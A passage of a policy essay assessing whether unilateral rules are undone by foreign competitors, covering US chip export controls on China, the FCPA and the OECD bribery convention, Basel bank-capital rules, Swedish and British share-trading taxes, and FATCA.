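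The lower figure, 25 to 1, is more believable, because a hundred times Huawei's 200,000 chips would be 20 million, far more than Nvidia sold in 2025. Even 25 to 1 is a very large gap, and the same analysis expects Huawei's share to fall to 2% in 2027. Huawei's production can grow quickly and still shrink relative to Nvidia's if Nvidia's grows faster.

China's main difficulty is equipment. Without EUV machines, its factories can't make the best chips cheaply or in large numbers, and it can't yet make fast memory at scale. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. ASML took many years to go from its first prototypes to reliable production, though a country that knows the method works may need less time.

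Chinese chips are taking over the Chinese market partly because Beijing limits imports from a better competitor, so their sales there are a poor guide to their quality. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, take the import limits as a sign that China isn't putting a race to human-level AI above everything else, since a country that did wouldn't refuse the better chip. That seems right, but Beijing may also be accepting slower progress now to guarantee customers for Huawei and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

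If so, the controls may have sped up the Chinese chip industry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding also warns that supply chains may shift beyond the reach of later controls. Anthropic replies that China's main industrial plan and its national chip fund began years before the controls and still haven't closed the gap. Both could be true, because the Chinese government wanted its own chips before 2022, but Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy them while Nvidia's were on sale.

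### How far behind are Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite three years of tighter controls. They think the controls may have helped China catch up by pushing it to develop cheaper models and give them away. Their main figure comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose among many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

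That figure measures popularity more than ability, because a developer with a routine task will pick the cheapest model that can do it, even if a better one exists. The two sides disagree less about ability than their rhetoric suggests. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the leading Chinese models "at or near the frontier", and Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure the lag directly, by asking how long Chinese companies take to match the best American model. These are among the more useful public figures on models and computing power, though none is very precise:

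| Measure | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average lag of Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Current American lead in models | At least several months | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Huawei's output of computing power, compared with Nvidia's | 4% in 2026 | Anthropic, citing an analysis of company plans |
| Share of computing power in known large AI clusters | US 75%, China 15% | Epoch AI, early 2025 |
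| American computing power compared with China's, if the US tightens its controls | 11 to 1 | Anthropic, citing another study |

The gap in models is small compared with the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, an 11-fold shortage equals about 1.6 years of growth (4.5^1.6 ≈ 11). That fits the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter rules could secure, but it is well over twice the average lag that Epoch AI found. The calculation is crude, because a country's total computing power isn't the same as what one company puts into one model. It still suggests something is helping Chinese companies do more than their own chips would allow.

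Anthropic attributes Chinese companies' progress to smuggled chips, overseas data centres and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, against their owners' rules. Critics give more credit to Chinese engineers, who have had to make better use of fewer chips. The early limits were also loose. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on about 2,000 H800s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do under the later rules.

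A narrow gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them it might have closed altogether. Chhabra told senators that the question was where the competition would stand if the controls had never existed. This is the right comparison, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since nobody can observe the answer.

Most parties to this argument have a stake in its outcome. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that tighter controls would hold back. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue, and wants that business back. The American government collects a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China, so it profits from sales it also regards as a security risk. Chinese officials would like Washington to believe that the controls are futile.

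Ding and the other critics have no such obvious commercial stake, but they aren't all independent of one another. The Cairo Review essay mentions an earlier analysis that its author wrote with Graylin. Ding's objection rests on research showing that militaries and economies took decades to absorb earlier technologies such as electricity. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months is worth little, and a stronger Chinese chip industry ten years from now is a serious drawback. If AI transforms military power by 2028, as Anthropic expects, that lead matters far more than the state of China's chip industry in 2036. The two sides therefore disagree as much about how fast AI will change the world as about whether China is getting round the controls.

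### The June 2026 order on AI models

On 12 June 2026, the American government tried to control access to AI models themselves. BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way to bypass the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

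Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the ban as the first American export control on an AI model and report that the Commerce Department had reversed it by the start of July. They accept that it had a serious purpose, because a model with strong hacking skills could help a hostile state if its safeguards failed. But Anthropic had barred users in China, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere, since September 2025, so in practice the order mainly cut off Americans and people in friendly countries.

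Competitors took advantage of the order. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that nobody could take them away.

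Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three foreign releases as responses to the order. The advertising certainly was, but large models take so long to train that Z.ai and Rio must have been nearly ready before the order. Whether foreign governments and companies moved their business matters more, but the ban ended within three weeks, which is too short to tell. The incident does show that models are much harder to control than chips because, as with encryption in the 1990s, customers can download a substitute, at least if they don't need the very best model.

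### Provisional verdicts

Each claim gets a single mark, for today.

| Claim | Mark so far |
| --- | --- |
| Allied suppliers would fill the gap | Wrong |
| China would get American chips anyway | Partly right |
| China would build its own | Partly right |
| The United States would have done better without the controls | Unsettled |

The first mark is fairly secure, though it would change if the Netherlands or Japan let their companies sell China the machines they now withhold. The second depends on numbers that nobody has, and would change to "right" if a reliable count showed that smuggled and rented chips had made up for most of the shortage. The third would change if a Chinese company matched the best American models using only Chinese chips, or if a Chinese factory began to produce advanced chips in volume on Chinese-made EUV machines.

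On the last claim, the evidence leans slightly against the opponents. China has fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have had, and the cost to American industry has been bearable. Nvidia lost sales in China, but its other customers have wanted more chips than it could make. The satellite companies, by contrast, had less work after they lost orders. In the opponents' favor, the controls provoked retaliation and may have helped Huawei, though the effect on Huawei could take another decade to measure.

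The November 2026 rule should provide better evidence much sooner. If rented American chips were keeping Chinese companies close, their models should fall further behind over the next year or two, provided the government enforces the rule. If the lag stays at around seven months, Graylin and Rosenwasser will have a much stronger case.

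## Bribery abroad: twenty years of a US rule that competitors did not share

The chip controls are too recent for a ten-year score, but the American ban on bribing foreign officials dates from 1977. For two decades, no other major exporting country had a similar law. Opponents said that American companies would lose contracts to competitors who kept paying bribes. Whether they were right about those competitors depends a good deal on the year one checks.

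### The payments behind the 1977 law

During the Watergate affair, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that companies had kept secret funds for illegal political donations. Some of the money had gone to politicians abroad. According to Longreads, Gulf Oil had set up a Bahamian company to channel such payments as early as 1959. The aircraft maker Northrop revealed it had paid foreign agents $30 million in two years to win deals, and Exxon admitted giving $46 million to Italian political parties. By 1976 the SEC had taken legal action against 65 large corporations. That year Japanese prosecutors arrested Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister, for taking money from Lockheed.

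President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in December 1977. As Christensen, Maffett and Rauter explain in *Policeman for the World*, the law makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business, and it requires companies whose shares trade in the United States to keep accurate books and proper internal controls. The accounting rules are often easier to enforce, because the government needs to show only that a company disguised a payment in its records, not what the official did in return. The SEC brings civil cases against these companies, and the Justice Department brings criminal ones.

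### The case against acting alone

According to *The Political Economy of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, critics objected from the start that Congress was taking away a tactic that foreign competitors could still use freely. Major American business groups lobbied against the law for most of the next decade. Germany, France and other countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income, so at a tax rate of 50% the treasury in effect paid half of each bribe.

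An example shows why the objection was serious. Suppose two equally good companies bid for a contract that would earn the winner $10 million in profit, and an official will take a $2 million bribe from the winner if it is willing to pay. If only one company is willing to bribe, it wins. Otherwise each has an even chance.

| Your expected profit ($ million) | Rival does not bribe | Rival bribes |
| --- | --- | --- |
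| You do not bribe | 5 | 0 |
| You bribe | 8 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law that binds only you cuts your expected profit from 4 to 0, while one that binds both companies raises it to 5. American companies therefore had good reason to want either repeal or a worldwide ban. Their rivals had good reason to resist a ban, because a rival makes 8 as long as only you obey.

A firm that doesn't bribe can still win a contract with a better or cheaper product, and the early law didn't restrict American firms very much. Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) notes that prosecutions were rare for two decades. American firms still felt the government was holding them to an unfair standard.

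### How much business did American companies lose?

In a 1981 GAO survey, more than 30% of the responding companies with foreign business said they had lost some of that business because of the law. When President Clinton signed amendments to the law in 1998, he estimated the losses at $30 billion a year in international contracts, or about 3% of American exports at the time. Both figures are somewhat doubtful, because companies rarely know why they lost a contract and it is more comfortable to blame a rival's bribe than a weaker bid.

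*Forbidden Payment* (Hines, 1995) used data on what companies did, rather than what they said, to compare American business in more and less corrupt countries after 1977. It used four indicators: direct investment, capital per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports. All four fell sharply in bribe-prone countries. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without making bribery much less important in international business. In the terms used for pollution, leakage was close to complete, because other companies paid the bribes instead.

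This is the opponents' best evidence, but *Corruption and Cross-Border Investment* points out that the sample contained only American multinationals. If companies from every country were becoming warier of corrupt places around 1980, studying only American companies would make that shift look like an effect of the FCPA.

Shang-Jin Wei's 1997 working paper *How Taxing is Corruption on International Investors?* compared American investors with those from other rich countries, using data on investment from 14 countries in 45 others in 1990–91. Corruption deterred the Americans, but no more than it deterred the others, which suggests the FCPA did not have a large effect. The data come from more than a decade after the law passed, so they can't rule out an earlier loss that had since faded.

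Studies of exports also found less damage. John Graham's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act: A New Perspective* (1984) found no harm to American export performance in the law's first three years. Paul Beck, Michael Maher and Adrian Tschoegl (1991) found a loss in bribe-prone countries, but only outside Latin America. Total exports may be the wrong measure, however. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2024) notes that bribes are easier to hide in the price of a dam or a fighter jet than in the price of wheat. A few industries could therefore have lost heavily without much effect on the total.

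Some American companies probably lost a fair amount of business, mainly in large contracts with corrupt governments, but the figure of $30 billion a year looks high.

### How competitors came to adopt the rule

In 1988 Congress softened the law somewhat and asked the president to negotiate a similar ban with the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Little happened for several years because the other members' companies benefited from not facing such a ban. By then American companies had largely given up on repeal and were pressing for foreign competitors to face the same limits, much as DuPont did once it expected regulation of CFCs at home. The Clinton administration also pushed for a shared ban, and Transparency International, a campaign group founded in 1993, rallied other governments. Bribery scandals at home had also made it embarrassing for several European governments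 to go on without a ban.

The OECD first addressed the tax deductions, telling its members in 1996 to stop allowing them. Germany did not do so until 1999. On 17 December 1997, two days short of twenty years after Carter signed the FCPA, governments signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each member to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* confirms that the United States was still alone in doing so at that point. The convention took effect in 1999.

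The convention has no court and can't impose fines. Members inspect one another's laws and enforcement in compulsory reviews, and the country under review can't block the findings or keep them secret.

The United States added a stronger incentive. The FCPA already covered foreign companies with shares on American exchanges, and in 1998 Congress extended it to other foreign companies if part of the crime, often a fairly small part, took place in the United States. In effect, complying with the FCPA became a condition of access to the American market, as complying with other American rules later did for foreign banks.

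Siemens, the German engineering company, came under the US bribery law when it listed its shares in New York in 2001. The SEC later counted at least 4,283 bribes worth about $1.4 billion, and in December 2008 the company pleaded guilty to breaking the law's accounting rules. It paid $800 million to the American authorities and roughly as much in Germany. Ten years earlier, German tax law had treated such bribes as a business expense.

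### Which countries enforce their laws

The convention now has 46 parties. Together with Ukraine, which is in the process of joining, they account for more than two-thirds of world exports, according to OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). China and India are outside. The figures on enforcement run to the end of 2024:

| Enforcement against foreign bribery, 1999–2024 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| People convicted or sanctioned in criminal cases | 752 |
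| Companies convicted or sanctioned in criminal cases | 315 |
| Further civil and administrative sanctions | 201 |
| Parties with no sanction of any kind | 16 of 46 |

Some of those 16 countries may have few cases to bring because they are small economies with few multinationals. Size doesn't explain all weak enforcement, though. Belgium has convicted five people and no companies since 2013, and many Belgian businesses act against corruption only under pressure from foreign regulators, according to Belga News Agency's report on an OECD review. Spain has fully carried out only 15 of the 70 improvements that the OECD recommended in 2022 and has done nothing about 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Enforcement has also slowed across the convention's parties, which sanctioned about 30 people a year in criminal cases up to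 2021 and about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

In its 2022 ranking of the main exporting countries, Transparency International put only the United States and Switzerland in the top category for enforcement. American companies could still fairly complain that many of their competitors faced less risk than they did.

Companies from countries outside the convention face less still. Terrence Chapman, Nathan Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, found signs that the convention increased bribery by companies from non-member countries. This fits the contract example, because bribes work best when the other bidders have stopped paying them.

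### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he objected to prosecuting Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" and called this a threat to competitiveness and therefore to national security. The White House complained that the law barred American companies from practices common among their international competitors. At the signing Trump said of the law, "It sounds good, but it hurts the country" (quoted in Global Relay's *Trump halts enforcement of FCPA, directs AG Bondi to revise guidance*). This repeated the argument of 1977, although most of the competing countries had since passed their own bans.

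The pause lasted four months. New guidelines in June 2025 directed prosecutors to concentrate on cases that affect American competitiveness, national security or drug cartels, as Jarvis (2025) reported in *Feds Reboot FCPA Agenda With Narrower Enforcement Focus*. The guidelines also allowed foreign authorities to take the lead where American interests are slight, according to the lawyers Nida, Reddy and colleagues. The law thus partly became a tool against foreign competitors who win business by bribery.

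Enforcement has since resumed at a lower level. The Justice Department resolved only two corporate cases in 2025, the fewest in many years, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026). The larger was a $118 million settlement with the Guatemalan arm of Millicom, a Luxembourg telecoms company. The SEC brought no cases that year, for the first time since 1999 (Jaeger, Compliance Week). It had brought none in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

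American companies still face some enforcement. In July 2026 Scoular, an agricultural company from Nebraska, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican border officials (Law360's *Scoular Agrees To $10M Deal Resolving Mexico Bribe Case*). Prosecutors have also continued to pursue individuals and obtained two more guilty pleas in October. In November they first used a 2023 law against foreign officials who take bribes, charging a former Honduran consul in Atlanta. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) notes that there are no public charges against the Tennessee company that allegedly paid.

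The department has also dropped some prominent cases. In May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss charges against Gautam Adani, an Indian billionaire, over an alleged bribery scheme of about $265 million. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that India could "better manage its internal systems" than American prosecutors could. The judge had demanded a fuller justification.

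### How other countries responded

Since Washington relaxed its stance on foreign bribery, most changes elsewhere have so far been towards stricter rules and enforcement, which suggests that other governments had not banned it only to satisfy Washington. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand applied to join the convention that year. In April 2026 the European Union adopted a directive with common definitions of corruption and minimum standards for penalties. The same month, the German government introduced a bill to raise the maximum corporate fine for a manager's intentional offence from €10 million to €40 million. In May the British defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £14.8 million in fines and costs over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria. In October Brazil reached a settlement worth about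 69 million reais with a Swiss printing company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*.

Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, interprets recent developments as a European commitment to maintain the norms without American involvement. It is too early to be confident of that, because investigations take years and often depend on evidence from the United States. In September 2026 the American government also left GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift*).

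The US government still cares whether rivals comply. In July 2026 it announced a 25% tariff on imports from Brazil, citing the country's weak enforcement against bribery as one reason.

The spread of the ban to other countries also limits what American companies can gain from the pause. An American company that has a business in London and pays a bribe in Africa can face prosecution in Britain whatever the Justice Department does, and a later American administration could still prosecute it too. Repeal in 1977 would have put American companies level with their competitors, but repeal today would leave many of them subject to the bribery laws of their competitors' home countries.

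### How the verdict depends on the date

| Date | Position of the competing countries | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1987 | No other major exporter had a ban | Right |
| Early December 1997 | Still none | Right |
| Today | 46 parties to the convention, at least 30 of which have punished someone | Partly right |

The prediction that competitors would keep paying bribes was completely right after ten years, and it stayed right for another ten. Today it counts as only "partly right". Most of those competitors' governments now ban foreign bribery and several punish it severely, but others barely enforce their laws, and China and India remain outside the convention. A test that stopped at ten years would have missed nearly all of this change.

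Other countries followed partly because the US kept its law in force. That gave American companies a strong interest in binding their competitors, and later gave American prosecutors the means to do it. If Congress had repealed the law in 1987 because nobody had followed, it would have removed much of the pressure that produced the convention. The European scandals and the campaigners also deserve some credit, and other countries might have acted eventually without an American example.

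The inference was partly right, since for about twenty years some American companies lost contracts while officials abroad went on collecting bribes from other companies. The law also gave the United States more honest company accounts and fewer scandals like the one in Japan, and these benefits did not depend on what competitors did. Over the whole period, the United States was probably better off keeping the law, because the shared ban is worth more to American companies than the freedom to bribe alongside everyone else, although the companies that benefited after 1999 were not necessarily the ones that lost business in 1980.

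## Bank capital, share-trading taxes and bank secrecy

American companies lost contracts under the bribery law because foreign competitors could still pay bribes. Financial rules look even easier to escape, since money can leave a country in seconds. Opponents of higher bank capital requirements, taxes on share trading and an end to bank secrecy all warned that business would move to wherever the rule didn't apply. Whether it could move depended mostly on exactly what the government regulated.

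### What capital does for a bank

A bank's capital is what its shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and repaid its debts. Suppose a bank lends $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors. If shareholders had provided only $4 million and depositors $96 million, the same loss would wipe out the capital and leave the bank $1 million short of what it owes depositors.

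In good years, however, shareholders earn a higher return if their bank has less capital. If the first bank makes a profit of $1 million, its shareholders earn 12.5% on their money. The second bank has to pay 2% interest on another $4 million of deposits, which costs $80,000. That leaves a profit of $920,000, a 23% return on its shareholders' $4 million. The second bank could charge borrowers less than the first and still earn its shareholders a higher return.

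A country that raises capital requirements alone puts its banks at some disadvantage. But it gets most of the benefit even if other countries don't follow, because its banks can absorb larger losses and the government that insures their deposits is less likely to have to pay out.

### How Japan came to accept the 1988 accord

In 1983, after several Latin American governments fell behind on their debt payments, Congress told American regulators to set minimum levels of bank capital. American bankers complained that their Japanese competitors operated with much less. Congress partly accepted the complaint, and in the same law it told officials to press other countries to strengthen their banks.

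Central bankers and regulators from the main economies were already discussing a common capital standard at the Basel Committee in Switzerland, but progress was slow. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard of their own. New York and London were the two most important centres of international banking, and the agreement implied that foreign banks would have to meet the standard to expand there. Japan and the other countries could either join and negotiate the terms or stay out and risk their banks' access to both cities.

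They chose to negotiate, and the Basel accord of July 1988 set minimum capital for international banks at 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, from the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and a rich country's government bonds at zero. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, but only $4 million for the same amount of mortgages. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned towards their capital.

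That concession became a weakness when the Tokyo stock market crashed. During the 1990s Japanese supervisors let banks understate their bad loans and count future tax savings that they would receive only if they returned to profit. Japan therefore complied partly through accounting. But its thinly capitalized banks cut back their foreign lending instead of coming to dominate world banking, and the government had to rescue several of them.

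The accord's crude risk weights also encouraged banks everywhere to pick the riskiest assets within each category, and the 2008 crisis showed that its 8% capital minimum was too low. These serious faults would have existed even if every country had complied fully.

### Waiting for one another over Basel III

Basel III is the set of stricter standards the committee agreed after the 2008 crisis. Its last part, from 2017, is often called the "endgame". Among other things, it limits how far large banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models to estimate risk. Countries were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the committee delayed that date by a year during the pandemic.

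| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| European Union | Most of the rules in force since January 2025; rules on trading risk postponed twice, to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Start planned for January 2027, and for January 2028 where banks use their own models of trading risk |
| United States | New proposal in March 2026; the Federal Reserve expects to vote by the end of the year |

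American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements considerably, and banks fought it with the usual comparison to foreign rivals. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, complained that American banks would have to hold about 30% more capital than European ones. The regulators never finished that version. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the March proposal as a second full attempt to implement the 2017 framework. Debevoise (2026), another law firm, notes that the proposal's main new method for measuring risk would apply only to the largest banks.

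The new plan would lower capital requirements overall, according to Deloitte's *US Basel III endgame 2026* (2026). A Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), puts the cut at about 5%, whereas the earlier version might have raised requirements by 20%. The United States may therefore adopt the endgame in a form that leaves its banks with less capital than before. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month. The proposal set no compliance date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, thought this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work.

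The European Commission justified its postponements by citing the need for a level playing field with American banks, and the Bank of England moved its start date to 2027 to see what the United States would do. American banks, meanwhile, cited Europe's softer rules as a reason to weaken American ones. Each side could truthfully say that its rivals weren't complying, partly because those rivals were using the same argument to justify holding back.

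In 1987 the two countries that controlled the best markets wanted the rule and could deny access to banks that didn't follow it. This time the United States is holding back, and nobody has seriously proposed barring JPMorgan from London or Frankfurt until it complies.

A bank also can't escape capital rules simply by booking a loan in another country, because the rules apply to its whole group, including foreign branches. Lending can still move to investment funds and other lenders that take no deposits and don't face the same rules. Much of this shift happens within the same country, so an international agreement among bank regulators doesn't stop it.

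### Sweden's tax on share trading

Sweden's experience is the best evidence for the warning that business will leave. In January 1984 it began taxing the buyer and the seller 0.5% each on share trades, and in July 1986 it doubled both rates. The government wanted revenue, but Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* also describes envy of high pay in the financial sector, which trade unions considered unproductive. Parliament passed the tax over the objections of the finance ministry and business. It isn't clear whether these opponents specifically predicted that trading would go to London.

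Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that large proportions of Swedish share trading moved abroad when the tax rate went up. According to Umlauf's figures, cited in the Canadian government background paper *Financial Transactions Taxes*, about 60% of trading in the 11 most active classes of Swedish shares left. Those classes accounted for half of all Swedish share trading, so about 30% of the total moved. By 1990, more than 50% of the total had moved.

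Data from Sweden's central bank make the later figure look a little high. Campbell and Froot (1994) used these data in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* to calculate how much of the trading in large Swedish companies' shares stayed in Stockholm. "Unrestricted" shares are those foreigners could own.

| Stockholm's average share of trading | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
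| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shares in the sample | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Unrestricted shares | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

By this measure, 44% of trading took place abroad in 1990. But the averages give every company equal weight, and Ericsson, the most heavily traded, did only 23% of its trading in Stockholm in 1989. That could explain why Umlauf's figure is higher.

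The last column suggests that the tax was not the only reason Swedish shares were traded abroad. Sweden had no share tax in 1992, yet 44% of the average company's trading still took place abroad. Some investors had probably become used to London and stayed. But London also had about a third of the trading in French and German public companies, so some Swedish business would likely have gone there even without the tax.

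Records of what large American institutions paid are the clearest sign of avoidance. In 1987 they paid taxes of 1.36% on buying and then selling Swedish shares, when the full rate was 2%. By 1990 they were paying 0.26%, although the rate hadn't changed. Campbell and Froot found little sign that these institutions traded Swedish shares less. Instead, they had stopped using Swedish brokers, and the tax applied only to trades that went through one.

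Swedish investors found the tax harder to avoid, because moving their money offshore cost three times the tax on a purchase and sale. They traded less instead. By 1988 the share tax raised 4 billion kronor a year, but the drop in trading reduced capital gains tax revenue by nearly as much.

In January 1989 the government extended the tax to bonds, at much lower rates. Bond trading in the first week was 85% below its level in the summer of 1987. The finance ministry had expected 1.5 billion kronor a year, but the tax raised 80 million in its best year. The bond tax was a worse failure than the share tax, but foreign rivals had very little to do with it. Investors switched to untaxed Swedish contracts that served much the same purpose, and hardly any of the trading went abroad.

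Sweden repealed the bond tax in April 1990 and the share tax in December 1991. Opponents of such taxes still cite Sweden. The IDC, which represents directors of American investment funds, uses Sweden's loss of business to London as a warning about what would happen if the United States taxed trading.

### Why British stamp duty survived

The trading that left Sweden moved to London, but Britain also has a share tax. Britain introduced stamp duty in 1694, and buyers of shares in British companies now pay 0.5%.

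Suppose an American pension fund had bought $1 million of Ericsson shares in 1988 and later sold them for the same price. It would have paid $20,000 in Swedish tax if it had used a Stockholm broker, but nothing if it had used a London one. If the fund buys $1 million of BP shares today, it owes Britain $5,000 whichever broker it uses. The British charge applies wherever the deal takes place and wherever the parties live, according to *Scope of Stamp Duty Reserve Tax (SDRT)*, part of the manual of HMRC, the British tax authority.

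Britain can collect its duty on share trades even when they take place abroad, because the duty applies to the legal transfer of ownership. An investor can change brokers or cities, but the company still has to recognise the buyer as the owner of its shares. The American institutions that had almost stopped paying the Swedish tax paid close to the full British rate in the same years. Capelle-Blancard (2023), in *The taxation of financial transactions*, reports that foreigners pay more than half of the British duty's revenue.

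That revenue is still large. The Intermediary's *Stamp Duty receipts rose by 20% in 2024-25* gives £18.2 billion for all stamp taxes, of which the main tax on land raised £13.9 billion. That leaves about £4.3 billion for shares and similar securities, the only other main category in HMRC's *UK Stamp Tax statistics*.

Investors do find ways round the duty. They can trade contracts whose value depends on a share without owning the share, or use depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares a bank holds for them. HMRC's *Tax when you buy shares* explains that shares entering some of these schemes incur a charge of 1.5%, after which people can trade them free of duty. Such receipts accounted for 16% of trading in British shares in late 1992. The tax also seems to reduce trading. Campbell and Froot calculated from earlier studies that turnover might be less than half what it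 would be without the duty, though that estimate depends on how strongly investors react to costs.

The much higher rate of Sweden's tax also contributed to its failure. Capelle-Blancard estimates that France's tax today, after allowing for exempt trades, is about a twentieth of what Sweden's was in the mid-1980s. The French tax, introduced in 2012, follows the British design, as do Italy's (2013) and Spain's (2021). Trading in large French companies fell by about 20% in the first six months, but trading in comparable foreign companies, which the tax didn't cover, also fell by 10%. Trading did not leave any of the three countries on a large scale.

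The warning still influences policy. France's parliament had voted to extend the tax to shares bought and sold within the same day, but President Emmanuel Macron dropped the plan. He told a newspaper, "When you're the only one doing it, the trades go elsewhere!" That was true of Sweden's tax, but it is less convincing for one that applies to French shares wherever people trade them. His practical objection was stronger, because the existing system collects the tax from end-of-day ownership records, and same-day trades don't appear there.

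A company can escape stamp duty by basing itself in another country, even if its shareholders can't. The British government seems to worry about this, since its November 2025 budget included a relief for companies that newly list their shares in the UK.

### How FATCA opened foreign bank accounts

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live or keep their money, but for decades it had no good way to learn what they held in Switzerland, where a banker who revealed a client's account could go to prison. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans evade tax and paid $780 million. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010.

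The law requires foreign banks to find their American customers and report their accounts. Banking groups warned that many banks would sell their American investments or drop American customers rather than comply. Some governments objected that their privacy laws forbade such reports.

Congress had no power over a bank in Zurich with no American branch. But nearly every large bank owns American shares and bonds, for itself or for its clients. If a foreign bank doesn't comply, whoever pays it American interest or dividends must withhold 30% for the US government.

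Suppose a foreign bank holds $10 billion of American bonds that pay 4% a year. Refusing to comply with FATCA would cost it $120 million of its $400 million in interest. If it also looks after $500 million for secretive Americans and charges them 1%, it earns $5 million from them, so the secrecy isn't worth keeping. Closing those accounts wouldn't be enough, because the bank would still have to register and check that it has no reportable Americans left. To escape FATCA, it would have to stop investing in the United States, and its clients would have to give up American shares and bonds too.

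Foreign governments therefore had a strong reason to help their banks comply. Under the most common type of agreement, banks avoid breaking local privacy law by reporting to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the United States. The US Treasury has reached agreements with 113 jurisdictions, although a few, including China's, have been agreed in substance but not signed. Talks with Russia ended after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but that summer Russia changed its law so that its banks could report anyway.

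Banks around the world spent heavily on new systems for FATCA, and some refused to serve Americans, which was hard on those who had lived abroad for most of their lives. Congress's tax staff expected the law to raise only $8.7 billion over ten years. These are fair objections to FATCA, but the burdens on banks and clients arose because foreigners complied with it.

### The country that won't join

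Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which each country's banks report the accounts of foreign residents and the governments exchange the reports every year. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands. In 2023 they exchanged details of more than 130 million accounts.

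The United States hasn't joined. Its government says FATCA already provides for exchange, but the country sends its partners much less information than it receives. American banks report interest and some other income paid to foreigners, but not account balances, and usually not the person behind a company that owns an account. The Obama administration promised to make the exchange more equal, but Congress never passed the legislation this required.

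Someone in Europe or Latin America who wants to hide money can therefore consider an American bank. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage, in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020), found that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by 11.5%. They also found signs that the United States was becoming an attractive place to move them. This leakage is to the country that had forced others to disclose account information, and those others have no equivalent of the 30% charge to use against it. A European tax on income paid to American banks would be possible in principle, but it would start a dispute with the country that has the world's largest capital market.

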